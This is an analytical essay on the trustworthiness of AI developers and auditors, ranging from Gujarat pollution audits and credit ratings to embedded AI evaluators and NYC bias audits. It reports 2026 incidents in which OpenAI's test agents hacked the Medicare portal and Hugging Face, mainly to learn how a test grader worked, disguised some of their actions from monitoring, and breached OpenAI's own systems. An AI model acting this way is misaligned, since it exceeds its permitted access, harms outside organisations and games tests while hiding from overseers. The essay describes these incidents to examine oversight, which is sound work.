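The most worrying finding for the hospital may be that the site could not guarantee that a ranked model was the one on sale. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, and it reached second place. The public version later ranked about 30 places lower. A hospital that chose Maverick for its second-place rank would have relied on the record of a different model.

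### Incidents that came out late

Customers can punish a developer only for failures they hear about. In at least two well-known cases in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, and the public learned of one much sooner than the other.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was looking up figures on medical spending. The company was testing it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

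| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |
| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, speaks about it publicly |
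| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

OpenAI emailed the agency twelve weeks after the break-in, having known about it for at least four weeks. The email went to an address the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public and sat unread for a day and a half. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese criticised the company's delay but also wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

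The other case is the break-in at Hugging Face, which outside investigators later examined. AI agents attacked the company between 11 and 13 July, and it disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

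OpenAI took about a week to admit to an attack that its victim had already made public, and twelve weeks to report one that its victim had not noticed. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and part of the difference has an innocent explanation. OpenAI found the Medicare incident only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review billions of test and training runs. But that doesn't explain the four weeks that passed after it found the incident. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, offered an explanation to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, saying OpenAI had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised immediate notice in future and a review of tests going back to November 2025.

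A twelve-week delay is longer than the median model spends at the top of Epoch's index. A customer who chose OpenAI's products in July because of its public record was relying on a record that left out an incident that had already happened. That customer may have moved to a newer model before hearing of it. Such delays weaken a developer's incentive to maintain quality.

The public record may be missing much more. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The number therefore comes from the company's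 own reports, which do not amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. Customers could have used this count, but OpenAI apparently produced it only in response to a prosecutor's questions.

The incidents happened during testing, so they are weak evidence of how often OpenAI's products fail in a hospital. They are better evidence of how the company handles bad news. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admits that it "should have handled our response better", and this open apology counts somewhat in its favour. In November the company agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI said independent reports would give people a clearer view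 of how developers manage risk, which suggests it no longer expects its word to be enough.

Whether the incidents cost OpenAI much business is hard to say, because nobody knows how it would have done without them.

### A promise that changed

A company's promises might carry over from one model to the next more easily than a record does, because they bind the company rather than a particular model. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. Safety advocates often cited the pledge as a reason to think Anthropic was more careful than its rivals.

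Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), and the newsletter Transformer covered it in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

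Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful company paused, less careful developers would carry on and set the pace, which might make the world less safe. The company added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had shown little interest in regulation, and that a developer could hardly meet the strictest security requirements alone.

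The argument about rivals is serious, and someone who cares only about safety could accept it. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. A pledge to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, because that is when pausing would set a company back most. The revised policy releases Anthropic from its pledge in that situation.

Anthropic announced the change openly and gave its reasons, which distinguishes it from an ordinary broken promise. A company that admits it will not stop alone may be more honest than one that keeps a grand pledge it would abandon under pressure. A customer who took the 2023 pledge as strong evidence should still lower its estimate of what voluntary pledges are worth, including those of companies that have not yet revised theirs. The pledge lasted less than two and a half years, which is long compared with the life of a model but short compared with the ten years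 a hospital may keep its software.

### Whether users' trust follows reliability

For reputation to keep developers careful, people must also notice reliability and adjust their trust to it. Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested a small part of this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). They showed participants a language model's answers and explanations for multiple-choice and short-answer questions that most people would find hard, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They then compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

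Participants overestimated the accuracy of the model's answers and were worse than its internal probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations raised their confidence without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to express doubt where the model's probabilities were low, participants became better at both estimating accuracy and telling right answers from wrong ones.

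The experiment used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and measured confidence in single answers rather than trust built over months of use. Its result about length is still a problem for reputation, because if people give a model credit for long explanations, a developer can improve its standing by making its models wordier. A nurse with no time to check an explanation could easily trust it more because it is long.

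For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, but 66% used them regularly. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. People's stated trust in AI systems is evidently a poor guide to how much they rely on them.

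Programmers get quicker feedback than most users, since bad code tends to fail when they run it. In the 2024 survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, 43% trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 31% distrusted it. A year later 33% trusted it and 46% distrusted it, although the models had improved on most coding tests. Programmers may have lowered expectations that had been too high, which would be good calibration, or they may have started giving the tools harder work. The survey did not measure how reliable the tools were for its respondents, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

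Australians were wary of AI before the Medicare incident became public. In an August 2026 JWS Research poll cited by The Straits Times, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. The poll question was about AI in general, so the answers do not show whether people distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

The hospital could learn more about its own staff by questioning them than by reading any of these surveys. It could ask the nurses how many of every 100 heart attacks they expect the assistant to catch, compare their answers with the number it does catch, and ask again after every update.

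## Whether auditors chosen and paid by the audited party report accurately

A hospital that finds a developer's record too short may ask for an outside auditor's report instead. In most industries, the company being audited chooses the auditor and pays the fee. An auditor that reports too many faults may lose the client, so it has a reason to overlook some. Outsiders can rarely tell how often this happens, because they have no second measurement to compare with the report. Four economists arranged for such a measurement in the Indian state of Gujarat.

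### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hires a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The court tried to limit the conflict of interest by barring firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and by letting the regulator strike off firms that file false reports.

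*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found signs that these safeguards were failing. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking all the required samples at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably reporting measurements they had not taken.

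With the regulator's help, the economists took all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put a random half of them under a new scheme for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- *Random assignment.* The researchers chose each factory's auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- *Payment from a central pool.* The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said, and none of it came from the factory.
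- *Re-measurement.* Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later.
- *Incentive pay.* In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of these factories without telling the auditors in advance.

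Auditors hired by the factories often misreported particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gases. They reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the engineers found that only 41% were. The auditors also placed 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. A reading there makes a factory appear to comply without being low enough to raise suspicion.

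The combined figures for all pollutants allow a rough estimate of how reliable favourable reports were, assuming that auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal. If they sometimes did, favourable reports were even less reliable.

| | Factory hires the auditor | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
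| Illegal readings that auditors reported as legal | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a favourable report | 1.5 | 7 |
| Chance that a favourable report was true | 66% | 92% |

Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading under the new scheme, so the scheme did not simply attract more honest firms. A hospital that asks only whether an auditor is reputable may therefore miss the more important question of who hired it.

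Factories in the new scheme also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the others about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

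Accurate audits reduced pollution mainly at the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. These factories faced the greatest risk of punishment if their pollution was reported accurately. When its own inspectors found readings above ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for readings up to one and a half times the limit.

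The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every factory in the scheme got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence about two of them. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when incentive pay began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, although something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors whose readings the engineers had recently re-measured also became more accurate at factories outside the scheme, perhaps because they thought the engineers might check those readings too.

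Nobody knows what random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on one another. A factory could bribe a well-paid auditor whose work nobody checks, and checks do little if a factory can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

The study lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors if it had gone on longer. The remedy may also be harder to copy in AI. Two teams can measure the soot from a chimney by the same method, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a developer's safety team can stop a release.

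### Website seals, bond ratings and accredited hospitals

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that charged sites to certify their privacy practices. Benjamin Edelman, in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), compared the certified sites with other popular ones. For an independent measure of quality, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites for unwanted email and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor judged 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others.

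On those figures, the seal's likelihood ratio was about 0.45. Because the ratio is below 1, the seal was a reason for slightly less confidence in a site. Edelman attributes this to *adverse selection*. Dishonest sites gain more from a seal than sites that people already trust, so they are keener to apply, and TRUSTe's checks were too weak to keep them out. He found that holders of a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau were slightly more trustworthy than average, so paying for a certificate doesn't always make it worthless. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised.

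The same conflict can arise in the much larger market for credit ratings. A bank that sells bonds backed by home loans pays an agency to grade them, and many investors will buy only bonds with a high grade. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), 83% of the mortgage securities that the agency Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

Those downgrades do not prove that fees corrupted the ratings. House prices fell across the United States at the same time, which the agencies had thought very unlikely, and an agency paid by investors might have made the same mistake. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, offers better evidence by comparing ratings paid for in different ways. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors and gave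 lower grades on average to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its grades rose to match Moody's.

Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. One compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. The other study found that, within a single agency, the staff who monitored complex bonds after their sale judged them more accurately than the business-minded staff who had first rated them. The gap between the two judgments predicted later downgrades.

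Hospital accreditation gives a less worrying result. American hospitals that want to treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, can pay a private body to accredit them or have a state agency inspect them. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Miranda Lam and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) compared the two groups using records of about 4.2 million patients at 4,400 hospitals, of which 3,337 were accredited.

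| Outcome | Accredited | Inspected by a state |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings met the study's threshold for statistical significance, and one favoured each group. Choosing and paying their inspectors evidently did not make the accredited hospitals worse, but patients could hardly use accreditation to find a better hospital. The comparison is of little use for judging hospitals that nobody inspects. It also does not show whether the private inspectors overlooked faults, because it measures patients' health, not the accuracy of inspection reports.

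### Whether auditors protect their own name

Defenders of private auditing reply that an auditor who misreports risks losing more than one client, because companies have no reason to buy reports that readers don't believe. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its clients after the fraud and soon collapsed too. Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation seems to apply directly. Under this theory, an auditor stays honest as long as its future fees are worth more than what it would gain by favouring one client.

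An auditor's fees come from the companies it audits. Customers harmed by a triage developer's product can stop buying from the developer, but a hospital deceived by an auditor has no fees to withdraw, even if it loses respect for the auditor. Duflo and colleagues point out that an auditor may even profit from a reputation for leniency, because factories prefer to hire lenient auditors.

Gujarat still had some good auditors. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the better ones appeared to earn more, though the estimates are imprecise, and that their clients received fewer costly penalties. But the paper suggests that these auditors used their good reputations to shield selected factories from the regulator's attention, which would be evidence against relying on reputation as a safeguard.

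The other cases weaken the defence further. TRUSTe was the best-known issuer of website seals, and Moody's and Standard & Poor's had built their reputations over decades. A market with only a few large auditors arguably gives each of them more to lose, and Duflo and colleagues accept that such markets offer better incentives. But they add that recent American history suggests these incentives are not enough unless a regulator watches the auditors. Concern for their reputation probably makes auditors more honest, but in these markets it was not an adequate substitute for checking their work.

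### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

An assessor of frontier AI that offends a developer may lose access, even if it loses no money. METR, for example, takes no payment from a developer for assessments like the one it made after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it needs a company's permission to study unreleased models or internal records. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its past evaluations. METR tested GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with their developers, and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without any company's involvement.

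METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate the breach. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July. In their first report they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so the company invited them back for two days in August. In their second report they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set for a third two-day visit.

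The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. Many of the transcripts were extremely long. Reading every transcript while on site would have required each of the three researchers to read about 72 a day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe in their report as often unreliable. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that these agents' results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reports. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, OpenAI's agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale.

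OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. The researchers did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's response. The report explains how about 1,200 agents came to cooperate and why about 700 of them joined the attack, but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

The researchers could freely describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. Their private report contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after hearing OpenAI's comments. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important. It said OpenAI had not, apart from the removals noted in the text.

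METR is unusually frank about the pressure it felt. It says in a footnote that it depends on good relations with companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. It also discloses using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the investigation.

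The report still described the agents' conduct in embarrassing detail, and it differed from the first public account on one important point. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had initially reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a test. METR concluded that they did it mainly to find out how the program that marked the test worked. This is some evidence of independence, since a Gujarat auditor who wanted to please a factory would be unlikely to report so much damaging information. But nobody repeated a sample of METR's work, so outsiders cannot estimate how much it missed.

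Companies may need to bring in outside investigators routinely after serious incidents. METR has urged companies to log misbehaviour by their agents and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's own investigation. At present the company decides whether to invite outside researchers.

### Different terms at the same company

OpenAI's terms have varied considerably between assessments. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Such a review can protect trade secrets, but communications staff also protect a company's image, and readers of the approved post cannot tell which aim prompted any change.

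METR and Redwood tried a closer arrangement between 21 July and 11 August, when each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

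| Assessment of OpenAI in 2026 | What the assessors could use | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | The model, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions | A post that OpenAI had to approve |
| Monitoring system (July to August) | Internal code, documents and some staff | A broad summary, without disclosing what OpenAI had removed |
| Hugging Face breach (July to August) | Agents' messages and transcripts, and staff who answered questions | A detailed report, with a statement about important removals |
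| Apollo's assessment (announced in November) | Agreed models, training data, records and approved staff | Two reports, with an explanation of how removals affect them |

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the monitoring system, but the public got only a summary. A hospital that read the summary could not have known whether OpenAI had removed a sentence about a secret algorithm or a paragraph about a serious fault. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach was more useful in this respect, because someone other than OpenAI vouched that any important omissions were disclosed.

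### The agreements of 16 November

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They would send *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company. OpenAI said their access would help them find failures that it might not have anticipated, according to ITPro. Each organisation has a separate task:

- *Apollo Research* will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for secretly working against their developers, whether models do so in tests or in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
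- *METR* will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. Within that run it can set its own priorities. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope.
- *Transluce* will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as the company intends. A follow-up of about eight weeks may come in early 2027.
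- *Goodfire* will analyse models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. It will also publish some of what it learns.

thezvi, who quotes the agreements at length, thinks Goodfire's task looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That refusal counts in favour of its independence, though a team whose main job is to help a client improve its product has a different task from an auditor's.

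The most detailed terms concern Apollo. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it makes the company look bad. This promise is valuable but may be hard to enforce, because an embarrassing training log will often contain trade secrets too, and OpenAI decides whether to hand it over.

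OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Suppose 40 employees work on a hypothetical safety system, and four of them know that it was switched off for a week. If Apollo picks ten employees at random to interview, it has about a 70% chance of reaching at least one of those four. If OpenAI chooses the ten and leaves out all four, Apollo can't learn about the shutdown from the interviews, even if everyone answers honestly.

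An employee outside the approved group can still approach Apollo, but the assessors must then involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Someone who wants to report a manager's bad decision may hesitate if the company will hear about it first.

If an approved employee tells Apollo about the week without safeguards, Apollo cannot publish this based on the conversation alone. It needs either OpenAI's formal confirmation or evidence that independently establishes the fact, such as a server log. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This protects readers, because they would learn that something was missing, though perhaps not that the safeguards were off.

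OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its two reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce has less freedom in one respect, since thezvi reports that it cannot share results about models used only inside OpenAI, which the public has no other way to examine.

### Employee-level access

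On 12 September, after Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Critics compare the November agreements with that promise, and the agreements fall short of it. An ordinary researcher at OpenAI can talk to colleagues without asking the company to approve each one, and can read internal discussions on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can use Slack and only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees at all.

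METR had described a similar standard in October. It wrote that outside experts would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as Mother Jones reports. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's agreed task was narrower than the one METR had proposed. (Mother Jones is itself critical of the agreements, and its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

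Some of the sharpest criticism comes from former OpenAI employees. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni wrote that he had heard assessors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, but nobody had a good answer. OpenAI had dismissed both men and a third safety researcher, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. Korbak and Balesni therefore have a grievance as well as inside knowledge, but the published terms support their main point. thezvi adds that the dismissals may make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors.

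OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says they have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. AI companies also have legitimate reasons to limit access. They fear that an evaluator could take secrets to a rival, and an embedded team with unrestricted access to Slack would see much that is unrelated to safety.

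However, OpenAI's own earlier argument makes its restrictions harder to defend. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments protect against blind spots. Von Arx makes the same argument for letting assessors interview employees freely, since employees can point out what an assessor has overlooked. If OpenAI picks the employees, its own blind spots may influence whom it picks.

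Apollo takes a middle position. It wants the same access as an employee, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide, but considers the pilot an ambitious first step. It also regards its right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. An assessor that hopes for better access next year has a reason to praise this year's terms, so its optimism deserves some caution. The right to state limits is still useful, because a hospital can read about them first and give less weight to a favourable conclusion where OpenAI withheld the evidence.

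In thezvi's view, a more basic omission is that none of the four tasks includes checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Such checks are much of an auditor's job under the definition of an audit used here. Apollo could find that a model behaves well without learning whether managers ignored a warning before releasing the previous model.

OpenAI also chose its assessors and can decide whether to invite them again, and the agreements do not change this. In the Gujarat market, this kind of control by the audited party did the most to encourage lenient reports. METR's refusal of payment removes one source of pressure, but random assignment would require someone other than the developer to choose the assessors. An outside team could also repeat a sample of the assessors' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

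TecnoAndroid reports that Anthropic made its pledge first, but that OpenAI seems to have been the first to act on the idea. If so, Anthropic had no terms equivalent to OpenAI's in mid-November. When they appear, the same details will matter: who chooses the interviewees, what the company can remove, and whether the assessors can tell readers about the removals.

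## Whether legally required audits of algorithms find the faults they look for

OpenAI could negotiate with its embedded evaluators over what they would see and publish. A legislature can set such terms by law for every company at once. New York City tried this with software that employers use to choose staff. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, and *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audits that Illinois will require of frontier developers have not begun, but researchers and state officials have examined New York City's audits in detail.

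### What Local Law 144 requires

Suppose a New York hospital uses a program to score 2,000 applications for nursing jobs. If the program falls under Local Law 144, the hospital may use it only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The hospital must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the program. The penalty for breaking these rules is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, though the law does not specify whether a violation means one program, one applicant or one job advertisement.

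The auditor compares how the program treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. The law does not require the auditor to compare results by age or disability, or to check whether the program picks good nurses.

The law also sets no pass mark. If the audit shows that the program selects white applicants at twice the rate of Black applicants, the hospital can publish that result and keep using the program without breaking Local Law 144. Other discrimination laws still apply, but other bodies enforce them, including the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Wright and colleagues point out that an employer that publishes a bad result to satisfy the city may be giving the EEOC evidence against it.

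### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the program selects, and then divides it by the highest rate of any group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the program selects 60 of 200 men and 45 of 180 women, the rates are 0.30 and 0.25. The impact ratio for women is 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.83.

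Under the *four-fifths rule*, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of *adverse impact*, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, whether or not the employer intended it. The EEOC calls this a rule of thumb, and it is not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt the rule, but employers and researchers commonly use it to interpret the audits.

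Some programs only score applicants and let the employer decide what score is high enough. For these programs, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of the whole sample, instead of the selection rate. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) call this unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs.

An invented example shows how much the cut-off can matter. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 550 men and 450 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is about 0.82, just above four fifths. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 63 of them are men and 37 are women, the ratio for interviews is about 0.59. A small difference between two groups' average scores often becomes a large one among the top few per cent, and popular employers choose from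 that group.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, tried to collect every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Some employers had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

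Researchers found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use software to track job applicants. The gap does not measure how many companies break the law, because the law will not cover some of that software.

| What Gerchick and colleagues found | Share |
|---|---|
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
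| Audits with at least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Audits that lacked the race or sex of some applicants | 83% |
| Audits with no identifiable date when the employer began using the tool | 86% |
| Reports based on real applicants' records | 75% |
| Reports based on test data | 16% |

Auditors paid by employers and software vendors still reported ratios below four fifths in over half of their audits, so they were not hiding every unwelcome result. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

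No audit should report a ratio above 1, because the law tells auditors to divide by the highest rate. Most of the audits that did came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes led it to divide by a lower rate. A job applicant could not safely compare one of these reports with another firm's.

The use of test data is more troubling. The law lets auditors use it when there are too few real applicants for a meaningful analysis. In some audits, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. About half of any large group will then score above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 however biased the tool is. A good result from such an audit is therefore no evidence that the tool is unbiased. Another auditor's test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

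Audits based on real records can mislead too, because an auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. The nursing applicant could find an audit on the hospital's website that included few or none of the hospital's own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same underlying results in audits posted by the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the clothing retailer Burlington. Pooling may be an innocent explanation, but readers cannot tell from the reports how each company's own use of the tool affects its applicants.

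Some companies nevertheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards, even when it lacked data on the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Readers therefore have no evidence that a biased tool would have failed, although clients might have kept failed audits private.

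### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex. Auditors must report how many do so but leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the omitted applicants could change the results.

They begin with one group and suppose that every unknown applicant belongs to it. The group's selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected all of them and highest if it selected all of them:

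lowest rate = known members selected ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

highest rate = (known members selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

They then divide each rate by that of the most selected group, which they hold fixed.

Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and the most selected group had a selection rate of 0.45. Another 50 applicants are of unknown race. The auditor reports a ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.89, which is above four fifths. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the rate for Black applicants would be 40 in 150, or about 0.27, and the ratio would be about 0.59. If all 50 were Black and the tool selected them, the rate would be 90 in 150, or 0.60. Black applicants would then be the most selected group, and the group with a rate of 0.45 would have a ratio of 0.75. The reported 0.89 is therefore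 compatible with a ratio below four fifths for either group.

The ratio can cross the threshold even in a moderate case. If only 12 of the 50 were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, the rate would be 40 in 112 and the ratio about 0.79.

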